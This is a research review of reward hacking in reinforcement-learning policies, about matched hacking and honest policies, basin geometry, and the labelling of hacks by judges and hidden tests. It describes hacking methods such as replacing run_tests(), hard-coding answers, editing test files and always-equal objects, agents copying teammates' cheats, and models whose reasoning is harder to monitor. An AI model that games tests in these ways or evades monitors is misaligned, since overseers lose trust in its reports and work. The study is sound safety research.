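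Wong and colleagues' runs on easier problems are an exception. Six hacking runs and four others give 24 possible pairs whose training differs only in the random seed. Doubling the length of these runs to 800 steps hardly changed the rates of hacking, so the runs seem to have settled. The intended policies probably earned less reward than the hacking ones, but these pairs come closest to having identical training.

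The evidence suggests that a run tends to settle on a hack once it finds one, but may abandon an honest solution it found first. In the coding environment, the model could solve about a fifth of the training problems before it discovered the hack, yet it still switched to hacking. Khalifa and colleagues likewise saw some models abandon correct solutions as hacking spread. Switches from hacking to honest solutions seem to be rare, although this is an inference from the lack of reports.

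Developers also cut hacking runs short. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports that its models copied fixes from a project's version history in early experiments. The developers then removed the history and other leaked copies of the code, and protected the test files. This makes sense for anyone who wants a useful agent, but it probably also means that few teams train a hacking policy to completion or keep its weights.

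### Policies that hack only part of the time

Many of the policies that do hack mix hacking with other behavior. In *Steering RL Training*, the hacking policies hacked in about 79% of test rollouts. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked about 61% of the time, and another hacked 96% of the time.

Policies that hack on some tasks and solve others distort the comparison, because their returns make hacks look more robust to weight changes than they are. Suppose a policy hacks on 60% of tasks, solves the other 40% and earns a reward of 1 on every task. A weight change that breaks half of its hacks and none of its solutions lowers its average return by 0.30. The same change would lower a pure hacking policy's average return by 0.50.

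Researchers could instead perturb the weights of a mixed policy and track its return separately on the tasks it hacks and the tasks it solves. Both measurements would share the same architecture, training and weights, but the tasks would probably differ in difficulty, because a model tends to hack the ones it finds hard. Return on hard tasks may be more sensitive to perturbation even without hacking.

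Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, came close to avoiding that obstacle. They put the correct answer, disguised as a problem number, in about a quarter of a model's mathematics problems, and the model learned to use it where it was present. The problems with planted answers all came from one source of competition questions, but an experimenter could plant the answers at random instead, so that the problems with and without them were equally hard.

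### Length of training and distance from the start

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts hack. The onset varied substantially between recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. Two policies trained for the same number of steps may therefore have spent very different amounts of time refining their final strategy.

The idea that hacking policies also move further from the starting model has weaker support. Wang and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model and the length of the written reasoning changed similarly in a hacking and a non-hacking model. However, the weights of two policies with the same KL divergence could have moved by different amounts.

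*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* offers some contrary evidence. It adds a penalty that keeps a model's predictions of the prompt's words close to those of the original model, but doesn't constrain its answers. On three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training. Learning to hack may therefore involve drift in how the model processes the task. Policies trained with and without the penalty would make a reasonable near-pair, since they share an environment and a reward, but the penalty itself could change the geometry.

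### Poisoned and clean networks

Image classifiers provide the best existing example of matched performance with opposite quality. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, who are not the group behind the boat race, deliberately trained networks that fit their training images perfectly and fail on new ones. Their recipe minimizes

L = (1 − β) · average over training images of [ −log p ] + β · average over poison images of [ −log(1 − p) ]

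Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The poison images are extra examples of the same kind, and β is their share of each training batch. The first term rewards right answers on the training images, and the second rewards wrong answers on the poison images. For a poison image, the penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1.

A clean network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly in a set of house-number photographs. On new images, the clean network scored 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. The two had the same architecture, initial weights and settings apart from β. If training accuracy stands for proxy return and test accuracy for true return, this pair meets every condition except identical training.

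Huang, Emam and colleagues then measured each basin as the region where the loss stays below 0.1, using 3,000 random directions. The clean networks' basins were larger in volume by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. In a network with 270,000 weights, like one they trained on another dataset, that difference would make the clean basin about 9% wider in each direction on average. When they varied β to produce networks of intermediate quality, the basins shrank steadily as test accuracy fell.

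Later work mostly agrees. Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to small training sets and found smaller basins even when the additions amounted to about 3% of the original data. They attribute the exceptions, a few networks trained with few mislabelled images, to low test accuracy and numerical error. Scherlis and Belrose poisoned an image classifier with 3.4 million weights and found that its KL neighbourhood was smaller than a clean network's. The difference appeared even on clean training images, which both networks classified well.

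These results seem to favour the conjecture that bad solutions are sharp, but the analogy with hacking is doubtful. A poisoned network has to give right answers on one set of images and wrong answers on another. Fan and colleagues found that adding correctly labelled images also shrank basins, so the number of constraints may matter more than whether the solution is bad. A policy that replaces run_tests() with an empty function meets fewer constraints than an honest one, so by this reasoning its basin would be larger.

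Poisoning also differs from hacking in how the bad solution arises. Huang, Emam and colleagues found poisoned solutions close to every point along an ordinary training run, yet the run avoided them all. Reinforcement learning finds hacks without anyone adding a term to the objective to produce them. Huang, Emam and colleagues released their code, so other researchers can reproduce the poisoned networks.

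### Training with the loophole open or closed

*Steering RL Training* has the most convenient nearly matched pairs of language-model policies. It trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with the loophole open and for 200 steps with it closed, using three random seeds and the same problems and settings. The policies trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of test rollouts.

The returns, however, are far apart. The hacking policies earned full marks in at least 93% of test rollouts, through either hacks or correct solutions. The original model could solve only about 12% of the test problems, so honest training would have had to raise that rate almost eightfold to match.

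Cost does not explain the scarcity, since each run took about three hours on four GPUs, and even the versions with extra monitoring cost about $60. The project's page on the funding platform Manifund, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, lists the whole study's cost as $7,909, and one user of the code reports there that it replicates. At $60 a run, ten near-pairs would cost $1,200. The environment and training code are public, but the trained weights apparently are not.

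Deng and colleagues have the largest collection of runs, having trained 325 policies in about 9,000 GPU-hours. They plan to release the rollouts, rewards and hacking labels, but apparently not the weights. They trained LoRA adapters, which would be roughly 130 megabytes each for their larger model, so the final weights of every run would fit on a laptop. Measuring basins would require those weights, because rollouts alone don't show what happens when the weights change.

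Wang and colleagues built pairs of hacking and non-hacking models using a method that guarantees unequal returns. They first trained a model without a loophole, then trained another with a loophole until its reward exceeded the first model's. They counted the second model as a hacking model only once it had passed that threshold. Stopping when the two rewards were equal would have suited a study of geometry better.

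### Models that learn hacking from examples

Researchers can also create hacking policies by fine-tuning a model on demonstrations. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) did this with harmless tasks to test whether the hacking would lead to other misbehaviour. This method produces hacking easily, but it does nothing to bring the model's return to a chosen level or to a peak. Even a model with public weights would therefore need further work before it could be used in a matched pair.

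*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, illustrates the difficulty. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to hack through reinforcement learning, if they learned at all, so EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When not asked to hack, a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model still hacked in about 25% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model in fewer than 5%. These two models differ in architecture, and neither hacks most of the time. EleutherAI does not appear to have released the fine-tuned weights.

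Fine-tuning a model on a small number of hacking examples before reinforcement learning works better. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. One model with seven billion weights did not hack under reinforcement learning alone, but it hacked in 96% of its answers when it was fine-tuned this way first.

In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and set the share of hacks at 5%, 10% or 20%. One model's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and around 50% with the other two. These policies went through nearly identical training and differ mainly in how much they hack. Training another version without hacks, on puzzles easy enough for that version to solve almost every time, could produce a nearly matched pair of hacking and intended policies. The code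 and environment are public, so another group could try this.

Outside researchers do not have access to the most realistic hacking policies. In 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* describes that study's model only as an unnamed larger one, and Khalifa and colleagues list the study among those that depend on private infrastructure. Only Anthropic could therefore measure the weights or check whether any two of the policies have equal returns.

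### Matching by checkpoint or by statistics

One objection is that researchers can match returns after the fact by saving checkpoints throughout a hacking run and using the one whose return equals the intended policy's. If the intended policy's return is 0.60, a hacking run that ends at 0.95 must have passed 0.60 on the way.

In the coding environment, the policy at that checkpoint would mix hacks with honest attempts. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time and hacks always succeed, the pass rate reaches 0.60 when about 38% of rollouts are hacks and another 22% are honest successes. The policy would also be changing rapidly. In the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, the gradient norm began to rise at about this stage, so a sharpness measurement would largely reflect the slope.

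Stopping early also changes the geometry. Scherlis and Belrose found that local volume tends to shrink during training. For much of training, their poisoned classifier had a larger volume than the clean one, and its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps. They attribute this to poisoning, which slows learning at first and makes the network overfit only later. A researcher who compared the two classifiers at step 20,000 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who compared them at the end.

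Another approach is to keep the final policies but measure them only on problems where both almost always earn the reward. This equalizes the returns without stopping either run early. But the intended policy's success is probably hardest to disturb on the problems it solves reliably, so limiting the comparison to those problems would favour the intended policy.

With many runs, researchers could fit a formula that predicts sharpness from return, then test whether knowing that a policy hacks improves the prediction. This correction requires the returns of hacking and intended policies to overlap. If every intended policy earns between 0.5 and 0.65 and every hacking policy earns more than 0.9, the data cannot separate the effect of hacking from the effect of return, and the result would depend on the assumed shape of the formula. Easier problems would help because they raise the returns of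 intended policies while still producing some hacks.

A better design would measure the sharpness of hacking and intended policies at many checkpoints and plot it against return, labeling each point with its step count and hacking rate. If sharpness differed between the two wherever their returns overlapped, neither return nor early stopping would easily explain the difference. The nearly matched pairs that researchers can already train could still answer the question, but only if the difference were far larger than the distortions from unequal returns and unequal training.

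## Why hacking is hard to label in rollouts

A matched pair is only as good as the labels for which of its rollouts hack. If researchers plant a loophole, a short program can label the rollouts almost without error. Labeling other hacks requires judgement, and comparing basins requires new labels whenever the weights change.

### What the formal definitions label

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to two reward functions, such as a proxy and a true reward, and a set of policies. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's returns under the two rewards, the rewards are hackable when the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

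J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, because the proxy and true rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders.

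Hackability is therefore a property of the two rewards, so the definition cannot be used to label a single rollout or a single policy. It also cannot be used to label a matched pair, which is two policies with equal proxy returns and unequal true returns, because equal proxy returns cannot satisfy the first inequality. Under the proxy that counts two rooms, for example, a robot that skips the kitchen and a robot that cleans everything both earn 2, while their true returns are 2 and 3. The two robots are a matched pair, but the rewards are unhackable under the definition.

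The definition also covers almost every realistic proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem of Skalse and colleagues about any set of policies that includes every policy within some distance of a given one. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them assigns every policy the same value. Knowing that a reward is hackable is therefore weak evidence that a particular training run hacked it.

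*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that does label policies, under which a policy trained on a proxy is hacking if its true return is lower than that of a chosen base policy. The choice of base matters. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with a language-model judge, a larger and a smaller model both learned to fool the judge. If the base is the model before training, only the larger one hacked, because it ended up far less accurate than it started, while the smaller one ended up more accurate. Both definitions also require the true reward, which is easy to obtain for school mathematics and usually unavailable elsewhere.

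### Cases on the boundary

Researchers label rollouts with working rules, and reasonable rules produce conflicting labels. One cause is a test that the instructions leave ambiguous. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard competition problems and let them read and edit the tests. In nine problems, the tests accepted only one of several correct outputs or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's agent Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems but only one of the other 145.

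Gabor and colleagues count hard-coding as hacking, but concede that changing an ambiguous test to accept every correct output might be desirable. One program calculates the right number, then checks it against known values to print the number of decimal places the test requires. GPT-5, acting as a judge, flagged this as hacking, but the human reviewers disagreed because the program does solve the problem.

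Excessive formatting is hard to label because it is a matter of degree. A list can help a reader, and a judge that overrates lists will reward useful and pointless lists alike. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets and includes a category for this kind of gaming, such as a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because the score partly depends on positive words. Extreme cases are easy to label, but no set number of superlatives separates hacking from enthusiasm.

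Judges often give inconsistent verdicts on such cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts that Claude wrote to specification and software engineers checked. About half contain a hack. When the researchers ran each judge three times on the same transcripts, its verdicts matched about 90% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time for manipulation of style and 57% for manipulation of the running program.

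An agent can also take a forbidden shortcut and still submit a correct answer. In *EvilGenie*, one of Google's Gemini agents removed the time limit from the test script, although its program was correct and passed the original tests. Gabor and colleagues labelled this as hacking, but the edit would not lower a true reward that scored only the finished program.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem by giving each of 173,561 coding transcripts two labels. The first marks any attempted shortcut, and the second marks only shortcuts that pass the visible tests while the program fails hidden ones. In 150 transcripts, the agent took a shortcut but its program still passed the hidden tests, so these count as attempts but not as successful exploits. The need for two labels gives some reason to doubt that hacking is a natural category.

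### Tests, file checks and impossible tasks

Held-out tests are the simplest method for detecting hacking. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten of each problem's test cases and suspected hacking when a program passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Across three agents, this flagged 14 programs. Seven were hacks, three were crude rules of thumb that happened to fit the visible tests, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The method also missed three rules of thumb that passed all the hidden tests and some hard-coding that failed even the visible ones.

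*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses only hidden tests to identify reward hacking. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks and counts the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates as hacking. In one run, Codex wrote a "compiler" that looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In another case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. Zhao and colleagues say that the second agent was not hacking deliberately, and that deliberate exploits were rare. The gap therefore mostly measures poor generalization, and a study of basins that used it as a label would largely compare good programs with bad ones.

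Comparing test files before and after a run shows exactly whether they changed, but not whether the agent hacked. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its correct program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and a file check flags this just as it would flag sabotage. The check also misses every hack that leaves those files unchanged.

How much a file check misses depends on the model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sorted the cheating of several models into four methods. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, in more than 79% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14% of the time, including writing objects that compare equal to whatever the test expects. If two policies hack in different ways, a file check will undercount one more than the other.

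*ImpossibleBench* removes most of the doubt about whether a model hacked by making honest success impossible. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. Any program that passes the tests therefore violates the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software.

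Impossible tasks cannot supply a matched pair, because an intended policy earns nothing on them. Researchers could still use them as a probe, measuring a policy's return on ordinary tasks and how often it hacks on impossible ones. But a policy may hack at very different rates on the two kinds of task, as Codex's results on ambiguous and ordinary problems suggest.

### Judges and human reviewers

Language-model judges can label any kind of hack, and they do well on short problems. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 caught 10 of the 12 hacks or rules of thumb that human reviewers had confirmed, and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other programs. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude judges caught 86–89% of cheating on competition problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. One judge accepted an agent's excuse that it was preserving "backward compatibility" when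 the task was to remove the outdated behaviour.

Those judges date from 2025, but newer results also show a drop on long transcripts. Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive judges, the best of which was 93% accurate. Among the judges with complete results, the four strongest had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long transcripts with tool use than on four other sources. The sources differ in many ways besides length, so length may not be the cause.

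Finding the exact step at which an agent hacks is even harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) inserted hacking commands into real transcripts of AI agents doing research and asked judges to identify them. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed commands and false alarms.

Human reviewers are the usual standard, but they disagree too. The engineers who checked TRACE scored 0.78 for agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, and METR estimates that 6% of the labels on the rest are wrong.

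Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human review. The three best judges on TRACE agreed with one another 90.9% of the time, but they must have made many of the same mistakes, because none scored above 63% on macro F1, which averages how well a judge identifies hacks and how well it identifies honest work. Two models labelled the shortcuts in much of Jiang and colleagues' data and agreed on 95.9% of transcripts. In that case, a human audit of 305 transcripts, with help from a language model, supported the final labels, matching them 97.0% of the time.

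### How label errors distort a comparison

A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of hacks that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of honest rollouts that it leaves unflagged. If a policy's true hacking rate is θ, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the apparent rate p as

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The best judges that METR tested caught 80–90% of bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of benign transcripts, so a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% are realistic. With such a judge, a policy that hacks in 90% of its rollouts appears to hack in 72.5% (0.80 × 90 + 0.05 × 10), and one that hacks in 10% appears to hack in 12.5% (0.80 × 10 + 0.05 × 90). The measured difference between the two policies is therefore 60 points instead of 80. If the sensitivity is only 50%, as it roughly was on the SWE-bench tasks, and the specificity is unchanged,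 the difference falls to 36 points.

With the first judge, a policy that hacks every time appears to hack in only 80% of its rollouts. No policy could then meet a requirement that hacks make up 95% of rewarded rollouts, and researchers might mistake a good matched pair for a mixture and discard it.

Labeling errors can exaggerate the effect of hacking on the geometric result or hide part of it, depending on the study's design. In a plot of sharpness against apparent hacking rate, the same difference in sharpness spreads over 60 points instead of 80, so hacking seems to have a third more effect per point than it really does. If researchers instead sort one policy's tasks into hacked and honest ones, the errors hide part of the difference between the two groups. Suppose that half of the rewarded rollouts are hacks, and that a change to the weights breaks 40% of the hacks and 10% of the honest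 solutions. The flagged group is 94% hacks and the unflagged group 17%, so the change appears to break 38% of the first group and 15% of the second, which reduces the difference from 30 points to 23.

If the judge's error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the first policy, this gives (0.725 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.90. The division also increases random error by a third here, and would more than double it if the sensitivity were 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, and that reusing it for another model assumes the judge's error rates stay the same.

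### Why every altered policy needs new labels

That assumption is a particular problem for geometry, because each change to the weights creates another model. The return alone does not show what the change did. If a policy attempts a hack in a share h of its rollouts, its hacks succeed with probability a and its honest attempts with probability b, the return under a pass-or-fail reward is

J = h·a + (1 − h)·b

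Suppose that a coding agent always hacks and always succeeds. Different effects of a weight change can produce the same return:

| Effect of the weight change | Rollouts that attempt a hack | Hacks that succeed | Honest attempts that succeed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | 1.00 |
| The agent often stops hacking | 50% | 100% | 20% | 0.60 |
| The agent makes more coding errors | 100% | 60% | – | 0.60 |
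| Honest work replaces hacking on easy tasks | 0% | – | 100% | 1.00 |

In the second row, the tendency to hack is fragile. In the third, the agent has lost some general competence, and the same damage might have hurt an honest agent just as much. In the last row, the proxy return stays level while the hacking disappears, so the basin of the return extends beyond the region where the policy hacks. A researcher who measured only the return would wrongly conclude that the hack was robust.

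Distinguishing these cases requires labels for attempts as well as successes. Successful hacks make up 50% of the rollouts in the second row and 60% in the third, a small difference given the errors most judges make. Attempted hacks make up 50% and 100%. Methods that infer hacking from passed tests, including those that use impossible tasks, miss the failed attempts.

Judges may also become less accurate as the agent's weights change. Suppose that adding noise to the weights makes the agent's code messier, and that a judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% as a result. A policy that still hacks 90% of the time then appears to hack 54.5% of the time. Correcting with the old error rates gives 66%, so hacking seems to have dropped by 24 points when it has not changed. No published study appears to have measured how a judge's errors change when the agent's weights are perturbed.

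Honest failures can also be mistaken for hacking, and a damaged policy produces many of them. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The visible score is the share of listed orders that the agent has marked complete, so the agent can cheat by dropping difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. In three scripted examples, the visible score was perfect although only half the work was right, but one agent had made honest mistakes and the other two had cheated.

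With one prompt, a small judge (Llama 3.1 8B) caught 13 of 14 attempts to cheat but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four of the 14 attempts. A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine and flagged one honest failure. If a weight change stopped all hacking and left only honest failures, the small judge with its first prompt would still flag more than half of the rollouts.

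Human labels could correct for this, but many are needed. Measuring 50 altered policies with 200 rollouts each produces 10,000 rollouts, which would take one person about 1,700 hours to label at ten minutes each. A judge could label them instead, but estimating its sensitivity with a standard error of four percentage points takes about 100 confirmed hacks. Estimating it separately for every altered policy takes 5,000 confirmed hacks, more than all the transcripts that METR reviewed. If the judge's errors depend mainly on the amount of noise, researchers could pool the policies at each of five noise levels and need only 500.

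Very small weight changes need no new labels, because a strict KL threshold limits the change in both hacking rate and return.

### Planted loopholes and stronger reward models

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing loopholes whose use a program can detect. In the LeetCode environment where a model can replace run_tests(), a program can look for the replacement and then run the real tests. This check works at any setting of the weights, requires only running the code, and records failed hacks as well as successful ones.

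Kezendirane obtained equally firm labels for a less obvious kind of cheating. The software replays every recorded action, reverses the suspected manipulation and recalculates the score. In the scripted examples, restoring the dropped orders or clearing the unsupported completions lowers a cheating agent's score from 1.0 to 0.5, while the honest agent's score stays at 1.0. A simpler two-rule check caught all 14 attempts and also flagged one of the 35 honest failures.

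When no program can check the work, a stronger "gold" reward model can stand in for the true reward, as in the summarization experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. Scoring each additional summary takes one more run of the gold model. But the gold model produces a score, not a label, so researchers must decide how far the proxy and gold rewards have to diverge before a policy counts as hacking. A formatting trick that raises both rewards equally causes no divergence.

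Planted loopholes are good enough for a first comparison of basins, so the difficulty of labelling does not explain why nobody has made that comparison in existing environments. It is much less certain that the results would carry over to hacks that nobody planted. Kezendirane tested whether judges could catch a third way of cheating, in which the agent adds easy orders from outside the task to raise the share it has completed. The two-rule check missed all 25 examples. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but never flagged them, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. A small agent tried this form of cheating without prompting in nine of 288 completed episodes, so it is not just a contrivance.

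Planted hacks may also differ in geometry from more elaborate ones. A planted loophole has to be easy enough for a model to find during a short training run, and exploiting it may take only a few lines of code. A hack that depends on many coordinated steps could be more sensitive to changes in the weights, so evidence that planted hacks lie in flat basins would not show that more elaborate ones do.

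However, unplanted hacks are scarce. METR found only 103 unprompted examples of models bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints, and reports that asking models to hack did not work very well. *Aligning Autoresearch* inserts hacks into transcripts. This provides labels for testing judges, but not for measuring basins, because the policy did not generate the inserted commands.

Wang and colleagues look for hacks without knowing the loophole in advance. They cut a model's reasoning short, force an answer and check whether that answer already earns the reward, since a shortcut usually takes less reasoning than a real solution. Grouping rollouts by this measure helped them find unknown loopholes in a dataset. Changes to the weights may alter how a model reasons even if it hacks as often as before, so this method would also need checking at each noise size. Researchers could plant several loopholes,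 design the detector without using one of them, and test how well it labels rollouts that exploit that one as the noise increases.

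## Why researchers report behaviour and not geometry

Researchers could already roughly compare basins using planted loopholes and short tasks, so the remaining explanation is that few of them have much to gain from it. Behavioural reports, which describe or count what a model does, require less access to the model, answer questions that developers and regulators ask, and often suggest a remedy. No source records why researchers chose one kind of study over another, so this explanation is an inference from what they publish and what some teams say about their priorities.

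Nobody appears to have counted how many reward-hacking papers use each method. The closest substitute is Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, which draws on roughly two dozen incident reports, benchmarks and training experiments. Rogero describes none of them as measuring the region of weight space around a model. This is weak evidence about the whole field, because the review is about what models do and might have left out any geometric studies.

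### Access to outputs and access to weights

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can count its hacks. The evaluator METR did this for OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR's staff read the runs with implausibly high scores. On another set, HCAST, no score can exceed 1, so they had a second model flag suspicious outputs and then reviewed those by hand. They found hacking in 0.7% of the HCAST runs and in every run of one RE-Bench task, without needing o3's weights.

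The forum post *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapts existing experiments into simpler scenarios that are cheaper and faster to run but somewhat less realistic. It provides public code for them.

Measuring geometry requires more access than observing behaviour. To test how a policy responds to random noise in its weights, a researcher needs the weights and a way to score rollouts. Computing a Hessian also requires gradients. Testing the conjecture that hacks are narrow peaks in the training reward requires access to that reward as well. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, so hacking there is only evidence of what the model learned in training. An outsider with o3's weights could find out how much noise stops it from hacking METR's tasks, but not whether it sits on a narrow peak of its training reward.

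*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a behavioural study can do without this access. Vaid ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents through the public interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, and fixed each experiment's design, sample size and main outcome in advance. The agents received programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, in which one faulty test rejects every correct program. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

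Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid could then change one detail at a time. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

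Most of Vaid's conditions had 84 agents, enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points at two standard errors when the rates are near one half. Many of the effects were much larger.

Vaid ran almost exactly 20,000 agents in 17 experiments on how cheating starts, spreads and stops. A geometric study would need 20,000 rollouts to test 50 altered versions of each policy in one matched pair, with 200 rollouts per version, and would produce only a rough comparison of that pair. A researcher with a fixed budget and no access to weights can therefore easily choose to study behaviour.

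Limited access is only part of the explanation. Small open models have public weights, and researchers have trained them to hack using public code. Vaid ran two open models with eight billion weights each on a single GPU. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether it had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive. Vaid had the model's weights and used them to read its activity, which tests whether the accepted label acts as permission more directly than measuring a basin would.

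Developers have the weights, gradients and training rewards of their own models, so lack of access does not explain why they have published no comparison either. They could also take measurements for outsiders. OpenAI ran a hacking classifier written by METR on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and shared 25 examples. A developer could similarly run a noise test for an evaluator without sharing the weights.

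### What developers and regulators ask for

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with these duties.

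A company that follows the code must submit a report before releasing a model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists what the report should document, including risk analysis, model behaviour and external evaluations. The rate at which a model cheats on coding tasks fits easily into such a report, but it is much less clear how a regulator would use the width of the model's basin.

The code does not rule out geometric measurements, though. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines model evaluations as "a range of methods" for assessing systemic risks, and says companies should often adopt at least the state of the art. If a geometric measurement reliably predicted hacking, companies could include it in their evaluations and might eventually have to. Regulators may also be asking for rates and incidents because researchers already know how to report them.

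Developers' own publications show a similar emphasis. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the company's alignment team, features three posts under evaluation and oversight, two of which investigate unintended actions or cybersecurity incidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) describes a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour and explain its causes to the public.

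The same post cites two recent findings that developers published with their models. Anthropic's system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings matter for whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

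Customers also care about rates. Rogero describes an audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution. Anyone choosing a coding model by its benchmark score can use that figure immediately.

### What to do with a sharpness figure

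Researchers can often use a behavioural result to decide what to try next, or what not to bother with. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times under each of several instructions. The model planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designers had probably intended. With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 95% could easily be chance, but clear instructions did not solve the problem. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring code instead of punishing the model. Vaid similarly recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach a team before the system accepts a cheat.

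Suppose a report gives a hacking policy's largest Hessian eigenvalue as 300. Nobody has a threshold for judging whether that is good or bad. The eigenvalue depends on the objective and the scale of the weights, and even in supervised learning, sharpness is only weakly linked to generalization.

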